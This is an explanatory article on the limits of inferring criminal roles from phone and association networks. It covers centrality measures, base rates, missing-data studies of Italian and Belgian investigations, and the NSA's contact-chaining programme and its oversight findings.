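# Limits of inferring hidden roles from association and contact networks

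## What it means to infer a role from a network

Inferring a role from a network means trying to work out what a person does in or for a group from records of that person's contacts. The group may be a drug ring, a fraud scheme or an armed organisation, and the role may be courier, financier or leader. The records are often phone logs, but they can also be bank transfers or police notes of who met whom. The role is hidden because it is not in the records, so the analyst has to infer it from the contacts that are.

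Criminologists have used the approach increasingly over the past twenty years. Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd (2025) explain its appeal in *The Game is the Game*, a study of an Italian drug investigation. Researchers can derive the structure of a group from data instead of assuming a hierarchy in advance, and police can look for people who are worth monitoring or whose removal would disrupt the group. Both uses require inferring a fact about a person from a position in a network. A program can establish that a phone number connects two clusters of callers, but this doesn't establish whether its owner brokers drug deals or dispatches taxis.

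### A ten-person example

Suppose the police know that a man called Anton carries drugs for a trafficking group, and they obtain phone records for him and the people around him. Ten people appear in the records. The table lists what each of them actually does, but the police know only Anton's role.

| Person | What the person does | In contact with | Hops from Anton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | Courier for the group | Berta, Carl, Dina, Emil | 0 |
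| Berta | Anton's sister, who shares his flat | Anton, Iris | 1 |
| Carl | Shopkeeper who sells phone credit | Anton, Felix, Greta, Hugo | 1 |
| Dina | Journalist who covers the drug trade | Anton, Emil, Jonas | 1 |
| Emil | Organiser of the group | Anton, Dina, Felix | 1 |
| Felix | Second courier for the group | Carl, Emil | 2 |
| Greta | Customer of Carl's | Carl | 2 |
| Hugo | Carl's wholesaler | Carl | 2 |
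| Iris | Berta's colleague | Berta | 2 |
| Jonas | Dina's editor | Dina | 2 |

Each person in this example is a node, and each recorded contact between two people is a tie, which many papers call an edge or link. There are ten nodes and eleven ties. In other data, a node may be a phone number or an account. Real data may also show who called whom and how often, which this example leaves out.

Anton is the seed, the starting node, which the police already know or suspect holds the role. A hop is one step along a tie, and contact chaining means collecting every node within a fixed number of hops of a seed. The US National Security Agency's *Transparency Report* (2016) on its phone-records programme counts hops in the same way. It defines one-hop results as phone numbers in direct contact with an approved number, and two-hop results as numbers in contact with those. One hop from Anton brings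 in four people. A second hop brings in everyone else, including the second courier and the journalist's editor.

The police have reason to look near Anton because people with ties to each other tend to be alike. One source of this similarity is homophily, the tendency of people who share a trait to form ties. Emil and Anton may have met because both were already in the drug trade. If the shared trait is missing from the data, the homophily is latent. Another source is influence, which many papers call contagion, where one person's behaviour changes because of a contact's behaviour. Felix may have started carrying drugs after watching Emil grow rich. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that people with ties also tend to share surroundings, so the same event can affect several of them in the same way. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily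 and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that records of contact and behaviour cannot in general separate influence from latent homophily.

### Four different claims

An analyst could make four claims about any of these people: that the person is in contact with a member of the group, that they are a member, that they hold a given role in or for the group, and that they intend a given act. The analyst can easily move from one claim to the next without noticing, because the same tie may be cited in support of all four.

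Phone records are direct evidence of contact, although strictly they show only that two phones were connected, not who was holding them. They are much weaker evidence of membership. Only one of Anton's four contacts, Emil, is a member, and the proportion was not much higher in Project Caviar, a police investigation of hashish and cocaine importers in Montreal between 1994 and 1996. Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues (2021), in *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances*, describe how researchers built a network from the investigation. The surveillance data contained 318 people, of whom 208 were not implicated in the trafficking. Most of the 208 had merely been named in a conversation, and others were relatives or legitimate businesspeople. The remaining 110 were about 35% of everyone in the data.

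A person can actively cooperate with a group without being a member. *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption* (2022), which deals with two Sicilian Mafia clans, describes such associates, including entrepreneurs, pharmacists, lawyers and police officers. European law also distinguishes contact from involvement. *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which governs how police handle personal data, requires a clear distinction, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted persons, victims and others. It puts the "contacts or associates" of suspects in the last category, together with possible witnesses.

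A person's role is a separate fact from their ties and affiliations. Catlin and colleagues studied a network of 128 people and 280 ties from Operation Cicala, a two-year Italian investigation of a group that moved cocaine and hashish into Italy. The judicial file records each person's task (trafficker, support or courier, for instance) separately from any criminal affiliation, such as membership of the Calabrian mafia, the 'Ndrangheta. Investigators had wiretaps, covert observation and other sources to fill in those entries, but someone with only the 280 ties would have to guess at them.

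The usual way to guess a role is to compute a centrality measure, a score for how well placed a node is. The simplest is degree, the number of ties a node has. But Catlin and colleagues cite a human trafficking network in which the "madams" were prominent but had low degree, and they note that the people who coordinate daily work in criminal groups tend to be of middling status, not bosses. Positions also change during an investigation. In the invented network, Emil the organiser and Dina the journalist each have three ties, including one to Anton and one to each other, so very little in the pattern distinguishes them.

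The word "role" causes some confusion because in network science it often means a pattern of connections. *Revisiting Role Discovery in Networks* (Ahmed, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) lists examples such as the centre of a star, a member of a tightly knit cluster, and a bridge between regions. *Role Discovery in Networks* (2014) informally defines the task as finding sets of nodes with similar structural patterns. Under that definition, a program could correctly put Anton and Carl in the same set because each has four ties, but an analyst who read the set as "couriers" would be making an error.

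Patterns of connection need not follow an organisation's own divisions either. In *Partially Exchangeable Stochastic Block Models for (Node-Colored) Multilayer Networks*, Durante, Gaffi and colleagues (2024) analysed who attended the same 'Ndrangheta summits. Their model allows a group of similarly connected people to cut across the territorial units to which they formally belonged.

Network data give the least direct evidence of intention. The call detail records that the NSA describes include items such as phone numbers and the time or duration of a call, but exclude what anyone said, subscribers' names and locations. An analyst could attribute malicious intent to a courier who believes that the parcel holds spare parts. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake. Ahmed and colleagues observe that a person with malicious intent may look normal because the great majority of their ties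 are to people who play normal roles in society.

A little probability shows why evidence weakens from one claim to the next. The chance that a contact is both a member and a courier equals the chance that the contact is a member, multiplied by the chance that such a member is a courier. Take the Caviar proportion, 35%, as a rough figure for the first, and suppose that one member in ten is a courier. The product is 3.5%. Better evidence could raise the second factor, but it would have to be evidence that distinguishes couriers from other members, and the bare fact of contact does not do that. (The claims do not nest perfectly. A hired driver may carry drugs for a group without belonging to it. The driver's role then needs evidence of its own.)

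### Counting hits and errors

Judging a method requires comparing the people it flags with the people who really hold the role. If the police, who already know about Anton, flag everyone else with two or more ties, they will pick out Berta, Carl, Dina, Emil and Felix.

The base rate is the share of the population that holds the role. Here one person in nine is an undiscovered courier, so the base rate is about 11%. Recall is the share of role-holders that the method flags. It flags Felix, the only one, so recall is 100%. The miss rate is the share of role-holders it fails to flag, here zero. The false positive rate is the share of people without the role whom the method flags, here four out of eight, or 50%. Emil counts as a false positive because he belongs to the group but is not a courier. Precision is the share of flagged people who hold the role, here one in five, or 20%.

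These quantities fit together in one formula:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of the whole population that holds the role and gets flagged. The denominator adds the share that gets flagged without holding it. In the example, this gives (1/9 × 1) / (1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 1/2), which is again one in five. Recall is easy to confuse with precision, but recall of 100% means only that the method misses no courier, and a flagged person may still be unlikely to be one. Flagging all nine people would also achieve 100% recall, with a precision equal to the base rate. When a role is very rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most flagged people do not hold it.

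Many methods produce a ranking instead of a list, and researchers often summarise a ranking by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a random role-holder scores higher than a random person without the role, with equal scores counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the score is the number of ties, Felix scores higher than four of the other eight people, the same as Berta, and lower than Carl, Dina and Emil, so the AUC is 4.5/8, or about 0.56.

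All of these figures depend on the claim being tested. All five flagged people are in contact with a member of the group, so the list is 100% correct as a list of contacts, but 40% correct as a list of members and 20% correct as a list of couriers. Calculating the figures also requires knowing people's true roles. These are given in the invented network, but in practice they are inferred from convictions, informants or an analyst's opinion. Errors in the resulting labels, called label noise, distort both the methods that learn from them and the tests that use them.

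### From records to a decision

The full inference has six stages: records, network, expansion from seeds, score, label and decision. The phone company's logs are the records. An analyst turns them into a network by deciding, for instance, whether a single call counts as a tie and whether two numbers belong to one person. Ficara and colleagues report that this conversion has no standard method and depends on the analyst's judgement.

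Expanding a network from seeds determines who is included in it. In Operation Cicala, the police had 65% of the people in the network under surveillance. The other 35% were included because they had discussed illegal activities over the phone or committed offences with people in the first group.

Guilt-by-association scoring rates a node by the labels or scores of the nodes it has ties to. In a simple version, a person's score is the share of their ties that lead to a known courier. Felix scores zero, and Berta scores one half, the highest in the network, because Anton is one of her two contacts.

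A threshold turns the score into a label, and somebody acts on the label. The US Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) sets out both steps on a form that officers use to decide whether a Venezuelan citizen is a member of Tren de Aragua, a gang the US government has designated a terrorist organisation. Written or electronic communication with known members can add six points. Living with known members adds two, as does appearing in group photos with them. At eight points, the instructions call for the person to be "validated" as a member, and a warrant of apprehension and removal follows once a supervisor approves the finding.

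As a safeguard against weak evidence, the form requires the officer to consult a supervisor and the immigration agency's lawyers first if all the points come from symbols, such as tattoos, and from association. Messages fall under a different heading, so a relative who texts known members and lives with them reaches eight points without triggering that consultation. The relative is then labeled a member on the basis of two entries that both describe contact.

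Each stage takes the previous stage's output as given, so early errors carry forward. Suppose Emil uses a phone that the police never connect to the case, so he drops out of the invented network. Felix now has one tie instead of two and falls below the threshold. The rule flags Berta, Carl and Dina, none of whom belongs to the group. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help, because Felix now has the same number of ties as Greta, Hugo, Iris and Jonas. An officer who later reads "possible courier" in Berta's file cannot see that the label rests on data with a phone missing. If the police then take Berta as a new seed, her colleague Iris becomes a one-hop contact of a suspected courier.

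## From records to a network: missing, false and ambiguous ties

To turn records into a network, an analyst has to decide which identifiers belong to which person, what counts as a tie, which period to cover and where the network ends. Any of these decisions can add false ties or omit real ones, and the finished chart does not show which ties are doubtful.

### Matching identifiers to people

Phone logs contain numbers and police databases contain names, so the analyst has to work out which entries belong to the same person. *Forensic DNA databases as data sources for criminological research* (De Moor, 2018) describes false disaggregation, which splits one person into two nodes, and the opposite mistake, false aggregation, which merges two people into one.

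Splitting happens easily because suspects use several phones. Berlusconi (2012), in *Do all the pieces matter?*, notes that people in organised crime often use different lines for different contacts. Suppose Anton, the courier in the ten-person example, calls Berta and Carl on one phone and Dina and Emil on another. The network then contains two Antons with two ties each, and neither stands out. Names also cause splitting. Ficara and colleagues point out that police may enter the same person in their databases several times, and not always consistently.

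Two people can be merged into one node when they share a phone, or when the registered holder of a number is not the person who uses it. If Anton, a known courier, shares a phone with his sister Berta, then Berta's colleague Iris appears to be a direct contact of a courier. Berta may also inherit the label "courier", and any later scoring would be based on that error. Merging two men with the same name can do more damage if they move in different circles, because the merged node joins two groups that have no contact.

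### Deciding what counts as a tie

The judicial file on Operation Cicala, the Italian drug investigation, contains 1,344 dated interactions. Catlin and colleagues reduced these to 280 ties by connecting any two people who had at least one call or meeting. Under this rule, a single wrong number would count as much as dozens of conversations. Requiring at least two calls would remove most wrong numbers, but it would also remove the tie between an organiser and a courier who phones once and then arranges everything in person.

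Some ties are inferred from shared attributes rather than recorded contact. Isah, Neagu and Trundle (2015), in *Bipartite Network Model for Inferring Hidden Ties in Crime Data*, studied rogue medicine manufacturers and sellers on an online black market, whose dealings with each other were not in the data. They linked each manufacturer or seller to its products, then linked any two that shared a product. This can suggest leads, but the number of ties grows quickly. If *k* sellers offer the same product, the method produces *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ties, so twenty sellers of one popular drug produce 190 ties.

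DNA can connect events in a similar way. In *Be-ForIntel*, a Belgian forensic intelligence project, Stappers, Mauquoy and colleagues (2026) link two criminal cases when the same DNA profile turns up in both. They caution that such a link does not automatically mean that offenders dealt with each other or belonged to the same organisation.

### Choosing a period

Operation Cicala lasted 612 days, and the file contains no communication on 185 of them. A network built from a single day would therefore often be empty. A single network for the whole period treats a contact from the first month as if it were still active in the last, and it also discards the order of events. If Anton calls Carl on Monday and Carl calls Greta on Tuesday, a message can pass from Anton to Greta. It can't if the calls happen in the opposite order, but the network is the same in both cases.

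Catlin and colleagues deal with this by moving a time window through the investigation and scoring each person again at each position, instead of using a single network that gives each person one score for the whole period. Their score, a dynamic version of Katz centrality, counts the routes by which a person could reach others through calls and meetings in the order they happened. Each extra step in a route divides its weight by 100. The method separated people who remained central for the full two years from those who made key contributions for a limited time.

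The choice of window still needs a justification. Ahmed and colleagues suggest letting a program pick the time scale at which its model of the network has the least error. That makes patterns of connection easiest to model, but it may not make people's roles in the group easiest to see.

### Drawing the boundary

In criminal cases, the files usually set the boundary of the network. Berlusconi measured the effect in Operation Oversize, a 2000–2006 investigation of a 'Ndrangheta group in northern Italy, by building the network from each of three documents in the same case. The wiretap records yielded 182 people and 247 ties, the arrest warrant 146 and 189, and the trial judgment 89 and 114. Even the wiretap records were incomplete, because police in such cases discard conversations they consider personal or irrelevant.

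The people missing from the judgment were mostly on the edge of the network. In the wiretap data, they had 1.13 ties on average, against 4.37 for those who later appeared in the judgment. Researchers often have to work from judgments because these are public, and they then see about half of the people the police recorded.

Dropping marginal people also makes association look like stronger evidence than it is. The Project Caviar network that Berlusconi and other researchers analyse omits the roughly two-thirds of people in the surveillance data who were not implicated in the trafficking. Testing a method on that network doesn't show what results the method would give for the people left out.

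### Reading a role from a position

With a network in hand, analysts commonly take a high degree (many ties) as the sign of a leader and a high betweenness as the sign of a broker, someone who passes information or goods between others. Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two other people:

betweenness of *i* = sum over all pairs *j*, *k* of (shortest routes between *j* and *k* that pass through *i*) / (all shortest routes between *j* and *k*)

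If two people have two equally short routes between them and one passes through Emil, that pair adds one half to Emil's total. (Some authors divide the total by a constant so that they can compare networks of different sizes.)

The table gives both measures for the ten-person example. It also gives the betweenness if the police miss the tie between Anton and Carl, perhaps because Carl calls Anton from a second phone.

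| Person | What the person does | Degree, all ties | Betweenness, all ties | Betweenness, Anton–Carl tie missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | Courier | 4 | 21.5 | 14 |
| Carl | Shopkeeper | 4 | 16.5 | 15 |
| Berta | Anton's sister | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Dina | Journalist | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Emil | Organiser | 3 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Felix | Second courier | 2 | 1.5 | 18 |
| Greta, Hugo, Iris, Jonas | Outsiders | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

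With all the ties in place, Anton scores highest. The police already know about Anton, so their next candidate for a broker would be Carl. His score comes largely from a customer and a wholesaler who can reach everyone else only through him. Emil scores near the bottom because Anton and Carl provide shorter routes around him.

Without the tie between Anton and Carl, Emil comes first. Carl, Felix, Greta and Hugo can now reach the other five people only through Emil, which gives him 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. Felix rises from 1.5 to 18 for the same reason. Emil is the real organiser, whereas the complete records put a shopkeeper first. The incomplete records give the right answer only by luck, since nothing about Emil or his own contacts has changed.

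A false tie can mislead too. Suppose all eleven real ties are present and Greta, Carl's customer, misdials and reaches Jonas, the journalist's editor. Greta's betweenness rises from 0 to 2.5, while Felix, who really is a courier, falls to 1.3.

Leaders of covert groups may keep few visible ties, so low centrality is weak evidence of a minor role. Some may not appear in the records at all. Maeno (2008), in *Node discovery in a networked organization*, tried to detect such a person in a 107-person network of jihadist fighters. He simulated communications among the members, deleted the man believed to be the founder from every record, and had a program rank the records by how likely each was to be missing someone. He then checked as many top-ranked records as the founder had been deleted from. The founder had been in 78% of them, compared with 4% for records picked at random.

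This test was favourable because the simulated data covered every possible pattern of communication and the founder was a hub with eight ties. The program had trouble with two records in which he communicated with only one other person, who had no other contacts. A leader who dealt with the group only in that way would be harder to find. The program identifies suspicious records, but investigators would still have to work out who was missing from them.

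### Central because watched

Police observe some people in a network more completely than others. They tap the phones of people they already suspect and see all of those people's contacts, but they see an untapped phone only when it connects to a tapped one.

Suppose that twenty people all phone one another. Each has 19 ties, and nobody has any betweenness, because every pair is in direct contact. If the police tap two of the phones, the recorded network shows 19 ties for each of the two tapped people and only two for each of the other 18. Those 18 people form 153 pairs, and each pair seems to communicate only through one or other of the tapped people, who therefore have a betweenness of 76.5 each while everyone else has zero. The two would look like leaders and brokers, although they differ from the others only in having been tapped.

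De Moor cites Malcolm Sparrow, who wrote an early assessment of network analysis in criminal intelligence and warned in 1991 that centrality depends on whom investigators know most about. Berlusconi raises the same possibility for Operation Oversize, where the people with the most ties may have been the most active offenders or simply those whose phones the police tapped or whom they targeted early. She suggests that the problem is smaller in long investigations.

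Some evidence suggests that centrality in Oversize reflected more than police attention. People with a formal position in the 'Ndrangheta had the highest scores, and degree had a correlation of 0.59 with arrest and 0.26 with conviction, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. But arrest is a poor test of whether centrality identifies important offenders, because wiretaps produce both the ties and the evidence for an arrest. Conviction is a somewhat more independent test, since a court has to weigh the evidence, and its correlation with degree is much weaker. Membership is also different from role, and investigators targeting a 'Ndrangheta group have reason to watch its members most closely.

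Catlin and colleagues try to allow for uneven surveillance. They keep every tie the police observed and add others at random, using different probabilities for people who were under surveillance and people who were not. They then recompute everyone's rank and compare it with the original. They conclude that their measure can help distinguish people's contributions even when data are incomplete. But the simulation only adds ties between the 128 people already in the file, so it can't show what would happen if an important person were missing from the file.

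### How much errors change the results

The standard way to study such errors is to treat a network as complete, introduce errors, and check whether the same people still look central. Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006) did this in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, using random networks of different sizes and densities. They separately tested the effects of deleting ties, deleting nodes, adding ties and adding nodes. According to De Moor's summary, the errors ranged from 1% to 50%, with 10,000 repetitions, and the different kinds of error had broadly similar effects. The accuracy of centrality scores declined smoothly and predictably as errors increased.

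This finding concerns random errors in random networks. If it also held for police data, an analyst who knew the error rate could attach a margin of error to each score. But Borgatti and his colleagues warned that results could be quite different when errors in data collection are systematic, for instance when people with few ties are more likely to be missed.

Berlusconi simulated that kind of loss. She took five criminal networks built from wiretap records and removed between 5% and 50% of the people. Well-connected people were less likely to be removed, just as they had been less likely to be missing from the Oversize court documents. She also removed some ties between the people who remained, and repeated each test 1,000 times. The table shows how often the person who ranked first in the damaged network also ranked first in the original.

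| Network | People | Degree, 5% missing | Degree, 50% missing | Betweenness, 5% missing | Betweenness, 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversize | 182 | 62% | 27% | 28% | 5% |
| Caviar | 110 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Siren | 44 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 62% |
| Togo | 33 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Ciel | 25 | 92% | 84% | 66% | 62% |

In Caviar, the top person almost never changes, but in Oversize, losing one person in twenty is enough to put someone else first for betweenness in most runs. Berlusconi tentatively attributes this to two people having similarly high scores. Results are better on a looser test. Even with half the people missing, the person who ranked first in the damaged network was among the original top three at least 86% of the time. Berlusconi concludes that degree and betweenness are robust enough to help police identify key players.

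That conclusion is reasonable for the information lost between a wiretap and a judgment, which she set out to study. It is less reassuring about the information lost between the real group and the wiretap, because her simulation treats the wiretap network as the truth and assumes that central people rarely go missing. If the police never tapped the most important person's phone, the top three could stay stable and still leave that person out. A stable ranking also does not show that the people at the top hold the roles analysts assign to them.

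To find out who is missing from police data, researchers need a source that does not depend on the police knowing who the offenders are. De Moor, Vandeviver and Vander Beken (2020), in *Assessing the missing data problem in criminal network analysis*, used DNA from crime scenes. Two unidentified profiles from the same scene can represent two offenders who acted together, even if the police have no names for them. In the analysis detailed in De Moor's thesis, the police data covered burglary, violent theft, killings and sexual offences in Belgium from 2010 to 2015, and contained 73,837 known offenders. DNA added 16,092 unknown offenders, an increase of 22%. The number of ties between co-offenders rose by 44%, from 48,666 to 69,995, and the average offender's degree rose from 1.32 to 1.56.

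De Moor then tested whether the unknown offenders were like a random sample of all offenders. They nearly were in terms of degree, since removing 15% of people from the combined network at random lowered the average degree to 1.32, the same as in the police data. But leaving out the unknown offenders hardly changed the average betweenness, which was 3,715 in the combined network and 3,724 in the police data, whereas removing 15% of people at random cut it to 1,329. The unknown offenders therefore seem to sit at the edges of the network, where few routes pass through them.

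This could mean that the police miss marginal offenders and catch central ones. De Moor points out that unknown offenders could instead look marginal because the police have not identified them and so have not found their other ties. The DNA data cannot show which explanation is right, because they contain only offenders who left a usable trace, and some profiles may belong to victims. A suspect whose DNA the police never took could also appear twice, once by name and once as an unknown profile.

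Stappers and colleagues later made a similar comparison with data from 2016 to 2021. They used records from a local police zone because the federal police did not give them access to national records. Adding DNA links expanded the network from 2,872 cases and 5,344 ties to 3,284 cases and 5,696 ties. About 94% of the ties in the combined network were already in the police data, and the largest connected group stayed at 56 cases. The change was much greater for organised crime and serious offences, where the number of visible cases rose from 29 to 155. Since the nodes are cases, these figures do not show how any person's centrality would change, but they suggest that a police network can be nearly complete overall and still omit most of the cases in one category of crime.

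Missing data can also make arrests based on a ranking less effective. *Garbage in Garbage out* (2025) examines attempts to break up criminal networks by removing selected people when the attacker knows only part of the network. Missing data made the attacks less effective in every type of network, although centralised ones, such as a New York cocaine ring and the network behind the Madrid train bombings, remained more vulnerable. In a London gang and a 'Ndrangheta network, methods that worked well with full data became weak when even a fairly low percentage was missing. To dismantle either network, the police would need to know almost all of it before choosing whom to arrest.

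## Contact chaining: how far a search from one suspect reaches

Investigators usually start with one suspicious phone and work outwards through its contacts, a method called contact chaining. The best-documented use is the programme in which the NSA gathered the calling records of most Americans and searched them for terrorism suspects. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the programme worked. The board, an independent agency within the US executive branch, had access to classified documents and saw a demonstration of the system.

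### From the seed to the third hop

Phone companies sent the NSA records of which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, and the agency kept them for five years. Analysts could search the records only by starting from a particular phone number, called a seed. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organisation listed in the orders of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorised the programme. Approval lasted a year, or six months if the number's user seemed to be American.

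The suspicion could itself rest on contact. In the board's example, intelligence reports indicate that a person has emailed a known suspect to further terrorist activity, and other reports supply a phone number that the person is believed to use. Together these are enough to approve the number. If the other reports are wrong about who uses the phone, the search maps a stranger's contacts. Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler note in *MetaPhone*, a 2013 study of volunteers' phone records, that most of the seeds the NSA used between 2006 and 2009 fell short of even this standard.

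Once a seed number had approval, an analyst entered it and the software returned every number in direct contact with it. A single call in five years appears to have been enough to count as contact. The analyst could then extend the search to a second and third hop, but the software blocked a fourth. With all three hops, the analyst could read the complete calling records of the seed and of every first-hop and second-hop number. Third-hop numbers appeared as the other party to some of those calls.

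In 2012 the court approved an automated process that periodically searched out to three hops from every approved seed and put the results in a repository called the corporate store. Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using numbers that nobody had approved as seeds, and could combine the records with other data. In the ten-person example, an analyst could have started a new search from Jonas, the journalist's editor, merely because he is two hops from Anton, the known courier. Analysts needed grounds for suspicion to use a number as a seed in the main database, but not to search for records already in the store.

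### How fast the numbers grow

The usual estimate of a search's reach assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts, *d*, and that every contact is someone the search has not met before. Then:

numbers reached at hop *h* = *d*^*h*

all numbers within *h* hops, including the seed = 1 + *d* + *d*² + … + *d*^*h* = (*d*^(*h*+1) − 1) / (*d* − 1)

In the board's example, each number has 75 contacts, so the second hop reaches 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers and the third reaches 421,875. The third hop accounts for nearly 99% of all the numbers within three hops. The government later cut the limit from three hops to two, which Stanford News (2016) describes as a way to reduce the number of people caught in a search. In the example, this shrinks the outermost group from 421,875 numbers to 5,625.

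The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. On the same assumptions, the board calculated that the corporate store would hold records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. That calculation also assumes that no two seeds lead to the same people, which is unlikely if some of the suspects know each other.

Overlap between contacts makes the real figure smaller for a single seed too. Anton's four contacts are Berta, Carl, Dina and Emil. Apart from Anton, Berta has one contact, Carl has three, and Dina and Emil have two each, which makes eight. But the second hop adds only five new people, because Dina and Emil are in contact with each other and Carl and Emil are both in contact with Felix.

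A simple correction is to assume that the search has already reached a share *r* of each person's contacts. The number of new people at hop *h* is then *d* × (*d*(1 − *r*))^(*h*−1). The table compares the board's figures with the figures if half the contacts are repeats.

| Hop | Every contact is new | Half the contacts are repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 5,625 | about 2,800 |
| 3 | 421,875 | about 105,000 |

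Overlap at this level removes three-quarters of the third hop, and still leaves more than 100,000 people connected to one suspect.

### Hub numbers

Phone networks also contain hubs, numbers that a very large share of people call or receive calls from. Hubs increase the number of people a search actually reaches, and this increase can easily exceed the reduction from overlapping contacts.

An average hides this effect because following ties leads to well-connected numbers more often than picking numbers at random does. The average number of contacts held by a number at the end of a randomly chosen tie is:

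(average of *d*²) / (average of *d*)

Suppose 99 of every 100 phone numbers have 75 contacts each and the other one, a customer service line, has 7,500. The average number has about 149 contacts. But half of all contacts are with service lines, so a number reached through a contact has about 3,800 contacts on average. Multiplying 149 by 149 would therefore give much too low an estimate of how many numbers a two-step search reaches.

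Mayer and Mutchler saw the effect in the records of several hundred volunteers who had installed an Android app. Only one pair of participants had called each other, but more than 90% of participants belonged to a single connected group once the researchers included the outside numbers they had been in contact with. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5% of them. Other hubs included the shared numbers from which Skype placed calls, a line that Google used to verify accounts, and telephone spammers. On average, over 10% of participants were two hops from any given participant, and over 65% were within four.

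T-Mobile had more than 45 million US subscribers at the time, so one call to voicemail could put a suspect two hops from tens of millions of people. A route can also pass through two hubs. In one of the study's examples, a Skype user calls the suspect and another Skype user has called the delivery company FedEx, so everyone who has phoned FedEx is within three hops of the suspect.

A shared voicemail number is useless as evidence of a role, and the obvious remedy is to delete such hubs before searching. The board reports that NSA technical staff could remove "high volume" numbers from the data. Mayer and Mutchler found that court opinions mentioned this practice but did not suggest it was required.

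Deleting voicemail is an easy decision, but deleting a taxi firm, a pharmacy or a place of worship is a harder one. In the ten-person example, deleting Carl, the shopkeeper who sells phone credit, removes his customer Greta and his wholesaler Hugo from the search, while Felix, the second courier, stays within two hops of Anton through Emil. But if Felix had no contact with Emil and arranged his work only by leaving messages at Carl's shop, deleting Carl would also remove Felix, the one person the police were looking for.

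### Estimates from volunteers' phones

Mayer and Mutchler had only their volunteers' records, not those of everyone along a three-hop search, so they simulated the missing steps. In each of 10,000 runs, they picked a participant as the seed. If the seed had called a hub, they followed the hub's ties for the remaining hops. For each ordinary contact whose records they lacked, they substituted a random participant half of the time and followed that person's ties through the hubs. The simulated searches consistently reached a majority of participants' numbers.

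The researchers concluded that a single seed might have given the NSA authority to analyse the records of a sizeable share of the US population. They were describing what the rules allowed, with hubs included, and did not know how far analysts went in practice. They also warned that their volunteers did not represent American phone users and that the characteristics of the NSA's seeds were unknown.

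They and the computer scientist John Mitchell later published a fuller study, *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016). An app collected call and text logs and Facebook account information from 823 volunteers. The researchers extrapolated from the logs to estimate that one seed could reach roughly 25,000 people under the newer rules, which allowed two hops and 18 months of records. This is more than four times the 5,625 in the board's example.

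The paper describes its dataset as "small and unrepresentative" (reprinted in Boing Boing, 2016), so 25,000 is better read as a rough order of magnitude. The figure still suggests that, even with the two-hop limit, a search was far larger than people might expect from the phrase "contacts of contacts".

Mutchler told Stanford News that shortening the period covered could reduce the reach further. If a shorter period leaves each person with half as many contacts, then by the formula a two-hop search falls to a quarter of its former size and a three-hop search to an eighth. However, the search would miss contacts who call rarely.

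### What the bulk programme found

The NSA passed on very few of the phone numbers it could reach. In the programme's first three years under court approval, from May 2006 to May 2009, it sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 numbers. Calculating the precision of these leads would require knowing how many of the numbers belonged to people involved in terrorism.

The board examined twelve cases that the intelligence agencies had put forward as successes. It sorted them by what the phone records had contributed, and some cases fit more than one category.

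| Contribution of the phone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicating that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
| Supplying leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

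The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In nearly all the cases where the records added details, the FBI had obtained the same information independently. In one typical case, the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the NSA's email surveillance uncovered the plotter Najibullah Zazi. The phone records later supplied a previously unknown number for his associate Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew about Medunjanin and his connection to the plot.

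The one arguable exception is the case of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that an unknown phone number in San Diego was indirectly connected to a number in Somalia that the NSA associated with the armed group al-Shabaab. The FBI noticed that the San Diego number was also linked to its ongoing investigations. It identified the user as Moalin, whom it had investigated several years earlier until it closed the case for lack of information. The reopened investigation led to the 2013 conviction of Moalin and three other men for sending money to al-Shabaab, though none of them was charged with planning an attack.

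In Moalin's case, chaining worked as its defenders describe. The search produced a number, and other information gave the FBI a reason to look at it. The board thought the FBI might well have found the number anyway, and doubted that collecting everyone's records had been necessary, since the NSA was already tracking the Somali phone. A federal appeals court weakened the example further in *United States v. Moalin* (2020). It ruled that the bulk collection was illegal but upheld the convictions, because the classified file showed that the government had not needed the phone records to justify its wiretap.

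Officials also argued that the programme could have helped prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSA had listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid, but it did not know that he was calling from San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers. The board replied that the NSA already had the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for calls to and from it. The case is a good argument for following a suspect's direct contacts, but a much weaker one for storing a whole country's records or searching three hops out.

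### The two-hop successor

Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Under the replacement, which began that November, phone companies kept the records and the court itself approved each seed. The NSA sent the companies the seed and any first-hop numbers already in its data. The companies returned records within two hops, and the agency repeated the request periodically for up to 180 days.

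In 2018, the government obtained 14 orders based on suspicion of a link to international terrorism. These still brought in 434 million records involving more than 19 million phone numbers, according to a second report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, published in 2020. The record count includes duplicates. Adam Klein, then the board's chairman, thought it reasonable to assume that most of the numbers were second-hop contacts.

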